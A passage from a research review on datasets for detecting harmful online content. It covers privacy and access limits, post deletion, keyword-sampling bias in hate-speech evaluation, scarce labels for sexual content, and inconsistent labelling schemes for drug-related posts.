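University researchers seem to cope better with access restrictions. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed text datasets from clinics, support forums and other sources. Only nine of the 48 datasets are public, and the availability of half is unknown. Yet researchers generally cited the restricted datasets more often than the public ones. Puspo and colleagues attribute this partly to language and to the credibility of clinical data, so it isn't evidence that restrictions help. But it suggests that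 an access agreement is not much of an obstacle for academics with the right credentials.

Privacy rules don't block access to all data, either. The 2025 review reports that many mental health datasets from social media are openly available, but that researchers rarely release clinical data. This is compatible with what Long and colleagues found, because they looked specifically for data on suicide, while the review covers mental health more broadly. A researcher could have plenty of public posts about depression and still have very few about self-harm.

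Restrictions can also affect labels. Aguirre and colleagues point out that sensitive annotations are difficult to share between institutions and usually require expert knowledge. Most mental health datasets therefore use proxy labels, for example by looking for users who say they have a diagnosis. This makes it easier to build a large dataset but overrepresents people willing to disclose their condition.

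Privacy matters in hate-speech research too. Vidgen and Derczynski note that most researchers don't ask people who post abuse for consent, and that the data behind some highly cited papers remains private. Even so, dozens of hate-speech datasets are available. My guess is that researchers may feel less obliged to protect someone who posts abuse than someone who posts about wanting to die.

Privacy is a much weaker explanation for the gap in spam data, at least on social media, where spammers want as many strangers as possible to read their posts. For drug-related content, privacy may be more relevant to posts in which people describe their own use than to drug adverts.

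### Harm to annotators

Reading distressing material can harm the people who label it, but concern about such harm has also encouraged some research on toxicity. Zampieri and colleagues note that filtering posts by hand can cause symptoms similar to post-traumatic stress disorder, and they give this as a reason to automate the detection of offensive language. Vidgen and Derczynski list reducing the burden on moderators among the motives for building abuse datasets. Concern about harm therefore doesn't easily explain why the other categories have less data.

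The distress of reading such material may deter some teams from labelling self-harm or sexual violence. Jangra and colleagues removed images and profanity before they read a sample of posts, and Okulska and Wiśnios relied on trained moderators to classify the harmful stories. These precautions take time and money, but both teams went ahead with the work, so neither case shows that researchers avoid these subjects. Spam is unlikely to distress annotators, so distress can't explain much of the gap in spam data.

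### Deleted posts and closed platforms

For years, researchers could download tweets in bulk through Twitter's open API, which explains why so much toxicity data comes from that one platform. Tweets appear in 39 of the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed. But the API doesn't explain why researchers chose toxicity, since they could also have used it to collect tweets about drugs.

Moderation may have influenced that choice. Researchers who collect public posts get only what a platform has left online, and Vidgen and Derczynski note that most illegal hate speech is gone by then. The effect could be stronger for content that platforms remove automatically. On Facebook in the EU, automated systems make nearly all removals of spam and nudity, but few of those for bullying and harassment. If Twitter worked in a similar way when researchers built the early datasets, insults would have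 been easier to find than spam or sexual posts. This inference relies on recent figures from another company, which don't show how quickly posts were removed.

Posts also disappear after researchers have collected them. Several widely used datasets included only labels and tweet IDs, so anyone who wanted the text had to download it again, without any tweets that were no longer on Twitter. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate that one dataset of counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hate speech, lost more than 60 percent of its content within 12 months.

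Abusive posts are more likely to disappear than harmless ones. For example, a dataset might start with 1,000 tweets, 300 of them abusive. If 60 percent of the abusive tweets and 20 percent of the others disappear, 120 of the remaining 680 are abusive, so the abusive share falls from 30 percent to about 18 percent. The most blatant abuse is also likely to go first, which leaves a different and probably harder test. Two teams that download the same dataset a year apart may therefore report scores that aren't comparable.

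Reddit data has a similar problem. Among the posts that Jangra and colleagues linked to the trading of sexual content, about a third (24,576 of 72,868) had already been deleted, leaving only their titles. Any sign of trading in the body of a deleted post was lost, so the researchers treat their total as a lower bound.

Decay affects hate-speech datasets too, so it can't explain why there are more of them. But it probably does more damage to rare categories. If half the posts disappeared, a dataset with 3,000 hateful posts could still be useful, while one with 100 self-harm posts would have very little left to learn from.

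Collecting replacement data has become harder since 2023, when X ended the free access that many academics had relied on and Reddit began charging for heavy use of its API. These changes can't have caused the original imbalance, because Nakov and colleagues had already described it in 2021. But they make it more expensive to fill the gaps and to recover the text of older Twitter datasets. Some research still uses Reddit data. Jangra and colleagues, for example, obtained posts up to 2024 through Arctic Shift, an archive project that Reddit doesn't run.

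In the EU, Article 40 of the DSA creates another route by allowing vetted researchers to request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, including serious harm to people's mental health. The detailed rules for requesting non-public data took effect only in October 2025. These requests could give researchers access to recent posts in categories that are hard to collect from outside. But researchers have to meet security and confidentiality requirements, so a successful request is more likely to lead to a published study than to a dataset that others can download.

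## What keyword sampling does to a dataset

Researchers who get access to a platform's posts still have to find the few that belong to the category they study. If 0.1 percent of posts do, a team would have to read about a million random posts to find 1,000 examples. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) labelled 30,000 random Nigerian tweets and found 49 hateful ones. It also labelled 1,607 tweets picked with lists of hateful words and the names of targeted groups, and about a third of those were hateful. Keywords therefore turned up roughly 200 times as many hateful tweets for the same amount of labelling.

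A keyword sample leaves out every post without a listed word, so recall measured on it can be too high. It also has a much larger share of positives than the platform, which inflates measured precision.

### Recall on posts without a keyword

Imagine a drug dataset whose creators searched for a list of drug names. Every post in the test set contains one of those names, so the measured recall applies only to such posts. Recall for the whole category is a weighted average:

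true recall = (share of the category containing a keyword × recall on those posts) + (share without a keyword × recall on the rest)

Suppose 40 percent of drug posts contain a keyword, and the classifier catches 90 percent of those but only 20 percent of the others. True recall is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, but recall on the keyword-sampled test set is 0.90. The team can't correct the figure from its own data, because that data has no posts without a keyword.

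Coverage can be much lower than 40 percent. In the random Nigerian sample, 6 percent of the hateful tweets contained at least one of the search keywords. At that coverage, the same two recalls would give a true recall of about 0.24.

Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, found much higher coverage. They trained five kinds of classifier on five older datasets, ran them on a large random collection of tweets, and had people label a selection of the tweets that any classifier scored as likely to be hateful. Only about 13 percent of the tweets labeled hateful lacked a word from a long list of known hate words. But at least four of the older datasets came from keyword searches, so the classifiers may have missed many hateful tweets without such words.

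Rahman and colleagues then measured recall separately for the two groups. The best of three classifiers caught 55 percent of hateful tweets that contained a listed word and 27 percent of those that didn't. The second figure is only 4 tweets out of 15, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

### Precision at a realistic base rate

Precision also depends on the base rate and the false-positive rate, which is the share of posts outside the category that the classifier flags anyway:

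precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The table applies this to 100,000 posts and a classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Two of the base rates are the shares of sexual and self-harm content that Markov and colleagues found in random samples of OpenAI's traffic.

| Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
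|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (typical of a keyword sample) | 27,000 | 3,500 | 0.89 |
| 1.49% (sexual content) | 1,341 | 4,926 | 0.21 |
| 0.3% | 270 | 4,985 | 0.05 |
| 0.09% (self-harm) | 81 | 4,996 | 0.02 |

The classifier is the same in every row, so a team that knows the real base rate can correct its precision figure if the false-positive rate stays the same. But that rate may be different on a whole platform. It could be well below 5 percent, because the negatives in a keyword sample contain the same words as the positives and are probably harder to classify than ordinary posts. Even so, at a base rate of 0.3 percent, it would have to fall to about 0.27 percent for half of the classifier's flags to be correct. The rate could also rise if the classifier has learned to treat harmless words as signs of abuse.

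### Six abusive-language datasets

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found a clear case of this. They reduced the labels in six datasets to "abusive" and "not abusive" and trained the same simple classifier on each. Three of the datasets combined a random sample with posts that were likely to be abusive, such as comments by blocked users. The other three were collected using topics or search words that tend to attract abuse.

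The table gives each classifier's macro-F1 on its own dataset and its average macro-F1 on the other five, calculated from the individual results. The datasets are named after their first authors, except for Kaggle, which is named after the competition website.

| Training dataset | Sampling | Abusive posts containing an abusive word | F1 on own dataset | Average F1 on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
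| Kaggle | Random, with added abuse | 77% | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Founta | Random, with added abuse | 76% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Razavi | Random, with added abuse | 65% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Warner | By topic or keyword | 51% | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Waseem | By topic or keyword | 44% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Kumar | By topic or keyword | 33% | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Abuse without abusive words should be harder to detect, so Waseem's score of 0.80 is surprisingly high. Wiegand and colleagues traced the high score to how the dataset's creators collected the tweets. Many were sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so "football" and "commentator" appeared almost only in abusive tweets. When Wiegand and colleagues ran the classifier on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport, it flagged 70 percent as abusive, although at most 5 percent were. A drug classifier could make a similar mistake if nearly every training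 post with the word "pharmacy" advertised illegal pills.

Removing 25 such topic words from the Waseem data lowered F1 from 0.80 to 0.75, and removing the 17 original search words lowered it to 0.76. The classifier could also do well by recognising individual users' writing styles, because two users had written more than 70 percent of the sexist tweets and one had written 99 percent of the racist ones.

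The six datasets also came from different websites, so it is hard to isolate the effect of sampling. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore drew random and topic-word samples of 20,000 comments each from the same source. By a calculation from their results, choosing comments by topic words lowered macro-F1 by about 7 points on Wikipedia comments and 3 points on comments from another platform. With random sampling, the gap between the two sources was 16 points. The source of the text therefore probably explains some of the differences that Wiegand and colleagues found.

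But Razo and Kübler tested every classifier on the same kind of sample it was trained on. A classifier that associated football with abuse could still have scored well, so their result doesn't contradict the football test.

### A representative day of Twitter

A random sample is a better test of how a classifier would perform in use. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 240,000 tweets drawn at random from those posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and each of four countries. Three people labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful.

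The team ran Perspective, other public classifiers and two small language models on these tweets and on existing academic datasets. They compared average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 100 percent for a perfect classifier. Average precision was 87 percent on HateCheck, a set of test cases for known difficulties, 40 percent on the academic datasets and 9.4 percent on HateDay.

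Part of the drop occurs because average precision falls with the base rate, even when a classifier's error rates stay the same. Scoring tweets at random would give an average precision of roughly the base rate, which is about 31 percent on typical English hate-speech datasets and 0.4 percent on the English part of HateDay. Perspective got 59 percent on the typical datasets and 10 percent on HateDay. Relative to chance, it did much better on HateDay, so the low score doesn't mean it couldn't tell hateful tweets from ordinary ones. Hateful tweets were so rare that false alarms outnumbered them.

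That is still a serious problem for moderators, who would have to review at least 10 percent of everything posted that day, or 5.1 million tweets in English, to catch more than 80 percent of the hateful ones.

Political hate was much more common in HateDay than in academic datasets for eight of the twelve languages and countries. Classifiers did better where the mix of targets in the academic datasets was closer to HateDay's (a correlation of 0.76), while the number of labelled examples had no significant correlation with performance. This suggests that collecting more of the same data may not help much, though the finding is tentative because it rests on only twelve data points.

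The academic datasets came from many teams with different definitions of hate speech, so labelling rules may explain some of the gap. The Nigerian study is a cleaner comparison because the same four people labelled all the samples. The models Tonneau and colleagues tested had a mean average precision of 74 percent on tweets held back from the training data and 21 percent on the random sample. The 49 hateful tweets in the random sample are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is much too large to be chance.

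### How much applies to the other categories

Both formulas work for any category, but their inputs will differ. None of these studies measured how many drug, self-harm, sexual or spam posts a keyword list would find. Coverage may be low for drugs, where slang changes, and higher for spam campaigns that reuse the same phrases. Many self-harm datasets take their labels from subreddits, which would introduce a different bias.

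OpenAI's experiments are the closest direct evidence for two of the categories. Markov and colleagues trained a classifier on about 90,000 public examples and tested it on the company's own traffic. They then added synthetic texts and, finally, labelled texts from that traffic. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, essentially the same measure as average precision:

| Training data | Sexual content | Self-harm |
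|---|---|---|
| Public examples | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| With 69,000 synthetic examples added | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| With 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic also added | 0.94 | 0.62 |

For self-harm, the public data was close to useless on its own, which suggests that the gap between public data and real use can be at least as large as it is for hate speech. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keyword sampling, because the public texts were also shorter and came from different sources.

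### Wider keyword lists

The simplest remedy is a longer keyword list. Wankmüller (2022), in *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems*, tested this on German tweets about refugees, posts offensive to disabled people, and news articles about crude oil. She started with lists of ten highly predictive words and added as many as nine terms for each. She found the added terms with word embeddings, which represent words as numbers so that a program can find similar ones.

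Longer keyword lists found more relevant texts but also more irrelevant ones, and F1 usually fell. Ambiguous words were one cause. For example, "vegetables" was a useful search term for insults against disabled people, but the program then added "fruits", "potatoes" and "carrots" to the list.

F1 may penalise irrelevant posts too heavily for someone building a dataset, though. Labellers can take the time to discard those posts, but they can't recover posts that the search never found. This makes expansion more attractive, especially if someone checks the new words, as Antypas and colleagues did for X-Sensitive. Expansion still misses posts that contain none of the search words, and Wankmüller cites research showing that people are poor at listing all the relevant keywords.

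### Random samples and unseen keywords

A random test set solves both measurement problems, and researchers can combine it with training data collected in some other way. Wankmüller recommends setting one aside at the start. But when positives are rare, a random test set must be large to measure recall precisely, which makes it expensive to label. With 49 positives and a recall of about 0.5, the margin of error on recall is about 14 percentage points either way. A random sample of 30,000 OpenAI prompts would contain only about 12 examples of self-harm.

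Precision is easier to check than recall. A team can run its classifier on ordinary posts and label a few hundred of those it flags. Checking recall requires finding the posts the classifier missed, which are scattered among all the posts it did not flag.

Another option is to test the classifier on posts collected with different keywords from its training data. In X-Sensitive, about half of the test set (1,016 tweets) shares no collection keyword with the training data. A classifier that has memorised search words should do worse on those tweets. But Antypas and colleagues found those tweets by keyword too, so this test can't measure recall on posts that contain none of the collection keywords. Testing on another team's dataset, as Wiegand and colleagues recommend, has the same weakness if that team also used keywords.

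### Letting a classifier choose the examples

Active learning can find posts that contain no keyword. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, simulated it on existing abuse datasets by hiding the labels and revealing them only for the texts a classifier was least sure about. When 5 percent of the Wikipedia comments were abusive, training on at most 2,000 comments chosen this way gave an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for training on all 20,000. The advantage over random selection was larger when abuse was rarer. But 5 percent is far above most real base rates, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their source datasets contain mostly explicit abuse, which may have made the task easier.

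The Nigerian team instead labelled, in 25 rounds of 100 tweets, those that its classifier scored as most likely to be hateful. About 73 percent of the hateful tweets it found this way contained no search keyword, compared with 8 percent in the keyword sample. Models trained on these tweets also did better on the random sample than models trained on the same number of keyword-selected tweets. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that choosing the highest-scoring tweets worked better than choosing the most uncertain ones.

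Active learning often starts from examples found by keyword search. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) tested whether active learning can correct the resulting bias. They gave eight strategies starting sets that left out known subgroups of a category with a base rate of about 1 percent. On news articles, almost every strategy found the missing subgroup. On hate speech, strategies based on uncertainty found less of the missing material than random sampling did, probably because the classifier labelled these unfamiliar posts harmless with high confidence, so the strategies never selected them for human labelling.

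One strategy, discriminative active learning, recovered 55 percent of the omitted subgroups without a significant loss of F1. It selects texts that differ from those already labelled, so it may help find drug slang or indirect references to self-harm, although Silcock and Löwe tested neither. They also found that overall scores such as F1 did not show the differences between strategies. A team would therefore need to measure recall on the missing subgroups separately, which is difficult if it doesn't know what its keywords left out.

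## Sexually explicit text: few corpora and borrowed labels

Sexual writing is hard to sample by keyword because erotica, pornographic advertising, sexual harassment, sex education and sexual material involving minors share much of their vocabulary. But moderators need to treat these kinds of text differently. For example, some websites allow erotica for adults, while sexual material involving minors is illegal in many places.

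Datasets often merge different kinds of sexual content under one label. *Beyond Her* (2026) studies role-play with AI companions, chatbots designed for long-term personal relationships. Its "Sex" label covers arousing content, the promotion of sexual services and sexual content involving minors. A moderator who saw only that label wouldn't know whether to leave a message up, remove it or report it to the police.

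Labels can also be broader than their names suggest. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) uses ten groups of word patterns to detect "sexual coercion". Some match an ordinary request for an erotic story. Another matches the phrase "sexually explicit", so the label could apply to a parent's question about blocking sexually explicit websites.

Other datasets contain sexual text but don't label it. *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) used an existing tool to select 10,000 tweets, including some the tool had marked as adult content or spam. The annotation focused on emotions, offensive language and hate speech.

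### From word lists to classifiers

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, searched about 5.8 million web pages for a list of sexual terms taken from adult websites. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to train language models. At least one term appeared in 2.36 percent of the pages, three or more in 1.36 percent and ten or more in 0.73 percent.

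Luccioni and Viviano could compare their word list for hate speech with two trained classifiers, but they found no machine-learning method to compare with their list for sexual text. They therefore could not independently check how many flagged pages were about sexual health, or how many sexual pages used none of the listed terms. Research on such classifiers existed, since Okulska and Wiśnios cite a 2020 study of erotic text, but it may not have been easy for others to use.

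*Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, notes that the web corpus OSCAR now has labels for adult content. Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 3 million web pages, separating pornography and other harmful sexual content from sexual health and education. They classed 2.2 percent of their Common Crawl pages as harmful sexual content and 0.5 percent as health, education or similar discussion. The 2.2 percent figure is close to Luccioni and Viviano's 2.36 percent, but this may be a coincidence, because a word list can flag both kinds of page.

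GPT-4o had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87 on the sexual pages that specialists had labelled. Its F1 was higher for sexual content than for any of the other four harms. The test was small, though, with 41 harmful sexual pages and 40 pages of acceptable discussion.

*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) also had human readers check samples of web texts in several languages. Pornography usually made up 0 to 2 percent of the texts, with a high of 6 percent for Turkish, though the samples were too small to compare languages reliably. Even 1 percent of the 2.6 billion pages in the version of Common Crawl that Luccioni and Viviano used would be 26 million pages, so the shortage is mainly one of reliable labels, at least for ordinary pornography.

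### The labelled collections

*Facilitating NSFW Text Detection in Open-Domain Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Distillation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced CensorChat, the largest collection in the table below. NSFW stands for "not safe for work". *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) presents a newer collection of chatbot conversations.

| Collection | Texts | Who labelled them | Availability |
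|---|---|---|---|
| CensorChat | 87,376 chatbot messages and exchanges | ChatGPT and GPT-4, with some human checks | Public |
| AICompanionBench | 2,123 conversations, about 48% sexual | One person, who also consulted model predictions | Public |
| Mendu and colleagues | 491 web pages, 81 on sexual topics | Two specialists | Public |
| Okulska and Wiśnios, sentences | About 28,000 Polish sentences | Three people per sentence | No release announced |
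| Okulska and Wiśnios, stories | 550 Polish stories | Professional moderators, for the harmful stories | No release announced |
| Jangra and colleagues | 3,718 Reddit posts | Three people | Classifier only |

Ren and colleagues started with 43,851 snippets of conversation with Replika, a companion chatbot, that users had posted on Reddit as screenshots. Six language models screened the snippets, and the final dataset contains only those that at least four models flagged as unsafe. Its sexual category includes unwanted advances, conversations involving minors, and sexual chat that the user enjoyed.

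Ren and colleagues say the mix of categories reflects how common each problem is in companion chats, but this is doubtful because they selected conversations that models had flagged. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that sexual role-play was the main subject of less than 8 percent of relationship-related posts in companion forums. That figure doesn't measure private chats either, since forum rules and embarrassment may discourage people from posting about sex.

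The AICompanionBench labels are also biased towards the models that Ren and colleagues tested. The annotator's first labels agreed only moderately with the most common answer from 20 models (kappa 0.59). The annotator then revised the labels using the models' predictions as a reference, and the researchers scored the same 20 models against the new labels. Nineteen had a precision of at least 80 percent on sexual content, compared with three on self-harm. The gap between the categories may be real, but the scores are probably too high.

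Okulska and Wiśnios's Polish data shows why labelling single sentences isn't enough to identify harmful stories. They shuffled the sentences so that context wouldn't influence the annotators, and all three annotators agreed on 87 percent of the sentences. But a character's age or family relationship often appears in a different part of the story from the sexual scene.

A system that looked for these clues only in sexual sentences caught 14 percent of the harmful stories in the final test. Another system that also traced pronouns and other references to the same character through the story caught about 80 percent, with a precision of about 70 percent. Only 34 of the 164 test stories were harmful, so these figures are rough. The description of the sentence data lists 22,135 sentences, or 79 percent, as sexual, but the test results imply that only about 21 percent were.

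*Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a review of research on online grooming, lists several sets of chat logs for studying sexual messages sent to minors. Two of the main sets date from 2012. One is from a competition, and the other contains conversations between decoys and adults seeking minors. A classifier trained on the second set would learn how decoys write, which may differ from how children write.

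Jangra and colleagues studied whether people had consented to the sharing of their intimate images, which a general label for explicit content doesn't record. They searched five adult Reddit forums for terms such as "leak" and "hidden camera". Of the 3,718 posts they found, at least two of the three annotators marked 298 as showing signs of non-consensual sharing.

One of their classifiers had a recall of 0.98 on held-out posts from these forums but only 0.60 on a sample of 500 posts from ten other forums. A version trained with a different method had a recall of 0.86 on the first test and 0.89 on the second. A team that used only the first test would therefore have chosen the classifier that missed more posts on the other forums. The second sample probably contained few non-consensual posts, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

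Advertising was common in the Reddit data, even though the forums banned selling. Jangra and colleagues found 7,430 posts that mentioned a price, and many users directed readers to accounts on other platforms. But the researchers identified trading with a keyword list that included everyday words such as "deal" and "cost". The 3,718 human labels concern consent, so a classifier can't learn from them to tell an advert from erotica.

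### Borrowed labels

When human labels are scarce, researchers often borrow labels from another classifier or from a dataset made for a different purpose. A classifier trained on another classifier's scores inherits its errors. For example, if the first classifier marks advice about breast cancer as sexual, a second classifier that copies this mistake will score higher on a test labelled by the first, so researchers can't detect the mistake from that score.

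In CensorChat, for example, ChatGPT alone labelled the 71,997 training items. For the other 15,379, Qiu and colleagues compared labels from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and asked the models to reconsider when the labels differed. People checked only the items on which the models still disagreed.

The prompts for deciding whether a text was "NSFW" didn't define the term. Qiu and colleagues' own definition includes violence, profanity and hate speech as well as sexual content. Someone who wanted only the sexual examples would have to relabel the data.

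Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on the training items. It caught 96 percent of the NSFW items in the test set, but about four in ten of its flags were wrong according to the test labels (precision 0.59). ChatGPT had marked 24 percent of the training items as NSFW, while only 13 percent of the test items had that label after the comparison with GPT-4. If both sets came from the same mix of conversations, ChatGPT probably applied the label too readily on its own, and BERT learned to do the same. Some NSFW items in the test set could also be mislabeled as safe, because Qiu and colleagues counted some items as safe when ChatGPT declined to answer.

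Toxicity datasets are another source of borrowed labels. Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments include an "obscene" class, but it covers coarse language, and swearing at another editor isn't necessarily sexual. For *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) needed examples of explicit prompts for image generators but found few public datasets, so they used toxic Wikipedia comments as NSFW examples, along with image captions, descriptions of film scenes and titles of gore videos.

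Based on the percentages El Khader and colleagues report, toxic comments make up about a quarter of the NSFW examples in the final dataset, and captions nearly another quarter. The captions' labels came from an automatic score for explicit content. The researchers found many false positives among captions that scored above 0.9, so they kept only those with a score of 1. This may have removed many errors, but it probably also left the classifier with few borderline captions to learn from.

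Borrowed labels can affect unrelated research. *Persona-E²* (2026), a dataset of emotional responses to events, discarded any text that either of two public NSFW classifiers flagged. One classifier's developer has the same name as a DiffGuard author. If that classifier was trained on data similar to DiffGuard's, labels for insults on Wikipedia may have influenced which texts were included in a study of emotion.

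### What filters miss and what they remove

*DataComp* (2023) describes CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. To remove explicit captions, its creators used Detoxify, a classifier for toxic comments. They had no correct labels to test it against, so they chose a threshold by checking a sample by hand. They noticed that some explicit captions still got through, but a stricter threshold would have produced many more false positives.

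*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) later examined about 400,000 items from CommonPool. About 4,100 came from websites that an outside service had categorised as NSFW. The researchers read the captions of these items and found 211 that were sexually explicit, all of which had passed the filter.

From this, Hong and colleagues estimated that CommonPool contains between 6.3 and 7.2 million explicit captions. They call this a 95 percent confidence interval, but the same counts give a wider one of roughly 5.8 to 7.7 million. The true total is probably higher, because they considered only English captions from websites in the NSFW category. The estimate is only about 0.05 percent of the collection. Calculating the filter's recall would also require the number of explicit captions it removed.

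It is harder to determine what such filters remove by mistake. Hong and colleagues found that a quality filter was more likely to remove captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender". This filter uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to keep the 30 percent of items whose captions best match their images. It is separate from the NSFW filter, so the finding doesn't show that the NSFW filter mistook these captions for sexual content.

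The evidence of this problem is stronger for word lists. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the blocklist used to make C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, was more likely to remove text mentioning marginalised groups. Figures from Mendu and colleagues suggest that C4 may also have lost some sex education. Harmful sexual content made up 0.5 percent of pages in C4, compared with 2.2 percent in Common Crawl. Acceptable discussion of the other four harms was about twice as common in C4 as in Common Crawl, but acceptable sexual content was 0.5 percent in both.

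Filtering doesn't always have this effect. In FineWeb, another filtered web dataset, acceptable sexual content rose to 1.4 percent, while harmful sexual content was 0.9 percent. The three datasets also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of C4's word list.

Filters that use no sexual labels can also remove explicit pages. Luccioni and Viviano used a language model to score how closely each page resembled high-quality text, then divided the pages into three equal groups by score. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 1.98 percent of the lowest-scoring group and 0.08 percent of the highest. For pages with at least one term, the figures were 3.97 and 1.81 percent. A quality filter may therefore remove the most explicit pages but keep many with only a few sexual terms, whether they are health advice or erotica.

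### Chinese and Spanish data

*ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025) labels pornography separately from abuse, fraud, gambling and illicit advertising, with 1,000 examples in each category. This makes it more useful for moderation than a dataset with a single NSFW label, although a pornographic advert could still fit two of the categories.

Other Chinese research has labelled vocabulary instead of whole texts. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), experts classified 3,920 Chinese tokens (words and fragments that a language model processes as single units) and marked 277 as adult content. These labels can help researchers detect adult websites in a model's training data, but they don't include examples of sexual posts or of harmless posts that use the same words.

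Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán (2026) studied Spanish-language reggaeton and trap lyrics in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content*. These lyrics often use slang and double meanings that dictionaries don't include. They cite earlier research on Korean lyrics in which a dictionary filter had an F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.78 for simple machine learning. Their dataset has 210 songs, and they fine-tuned a GPT model on 100 of them, half of which an expert had labelled as explicit.

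After a round of corrections, the fine-tuned model classified 87 percent of 30 test songs correctly. It had no false positives, so it missed about four of the 15 explicit songs. In a separate comparison on about 50 songs, its labels matched the expert's 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for standard ChatGPT. The difference is about two songs, too few to show that fine-tuning helped.

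## Drug-related content: slang, old forums and unclear intent

Drug posts are full of slang, and a moderator has to work out the poster's intent as well as whether the post refers to a drug. Somebody who mentions heroin may be selling it, looking for it, glorifying it, describing their own use, giving advice on reducing harm, celebrating recovery or sharing a news story. The moderation definition by Antypas and colleagues covers selling, seeking and glorifying drugs.

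Researchers collected much of the other data for public health, where the main question is often whether the author uses drugs. Moderators need to know whether the post breaks a platform's rules, and the two questions can have opposite answers. A post about a relapse may break no rule, though it matters a great deal to a health agency, and a dealer's advert breaks the rules even if the dealer has never used drugs.

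### One post, different labels

*SABIA* (Ahmad, Ullah and colleagues, 2025) sorts 5,764 Reddit posts about opioids by whether the poster appears to be a dealer, active user, recovered user, prescription user or non-user. *LLM-Empowered Class Imbalanced Graph Prompt Learning for Online Drug Trafficking Detection* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) labels Twitter accounts instead of posts, as either drug trafficking participants or benign.

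The table applies the written rules of three datasets to the same posts. Real annotators might have decided some of these cases differently.

| Post | X-Sensitive | SABIA | Twitter trafficking dataset (label for the author) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An offer to sell opioids | Drugs | Dealer | Participant |
| A request for a seller | Drugs | Dealer | Participant, given evidence of a purchase |
| A boast about how good heroin feels | Drugs | Active user | Participant, if it counts as promotion |
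| An admission of daily use | No drug label | Active user | Participant, if the author seems addicted |
| Advice on injecting more safely | No drug label | Active user | Probably benign |
| A post marking two years without heroin | No drug label | Recovered user | Unclear |
| A news story about overdose deaths | No drug label | Non-user | Benign |

SABIA's "dealer" class includes buyers, because the guidelines require only a clear intent to sell, buy or distribute. This suits a moderator who has to remove both kinds of post, but not a health agency, which would probably want to treat buyers as people at risk.

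The "active user" class, the largest with 1,877 posts, is harder to convert because it combines boasts about getting high with questions about safer use. If a platform treated every post in the class the same way, it would either delete safety advice or leave up posts that glorify opioids. Someone would have to reread all the posts to separate them.

More seriously, the trafficking dataset's rules label anyone who appears to have overdosed or to be addicted as a trafficking participant. The same label applies to anyone with many connections to other drug-related accounts, which could include an outreach worker who replies to people in trouble. A moderator who suspended every "participant" would suspend some people who had never sold anything, and the labels don't show how many.

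Ma and colleagues used 288 keywords to collect 54,680 users from tweets posted between December 2020 and August 2021. Six researchers spent 62 days labelling the data. The final dataset has 28,839 users, of whom 3,437 (11.9 percent) are participants. When the team trained its system on a tenth of the users, F1 was 0.90 for benign users but only 0.51 for participants. Both the system and the annotators used connections between accounts as evidence, so even the 0.51 may partly reflect the labelling rule.

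The *annotated drug use tweets* dataset applies a single label, "drug use", to any tweet that refers to using, smuggling, promoting, encouraging, selling or buying illicit drugs. About 30 annotators spent more than six months labelling its 112,057 tweets, and 43 percent have that label. The dataset is large enough to train a good classifier, but that classifier couldn't distinguish tweets advertising drugs from tweets in which people admit to using them.

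### Two recent Reddit datasets

The posts in SABIA date from January 2023 to April 2024 and come from four forums on opiates, chronic pain, recovery and addiction. Ahmad and colleagues searched with a dictionary of drug names, slang, misspellings and coded phrases. Three people labelled the posts, with a kappa of 0.79. The best classifier had an F1 of 0.94 overall and 1.00 on dealers.

These scores are probably too high. Some of the coded search phrases were offers to sell, so the classifier may have learned to recognise those phrases.

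The test set is also larger than expected. A fifth of the 5,764 posts would be about 1,153, but the reported results cover 1,353. Two classes have about twice as many test posts as a one-fifth split would produce: prescription posts and posts by recovered users, which number 118 in the test set but only 312 in the whole dataset. The team may have duplicated posts from these classes, the two smallest, before splitting the data. Some test posts would then also have been in the training data, which would help explain the classifier's perfect recall on both classes.

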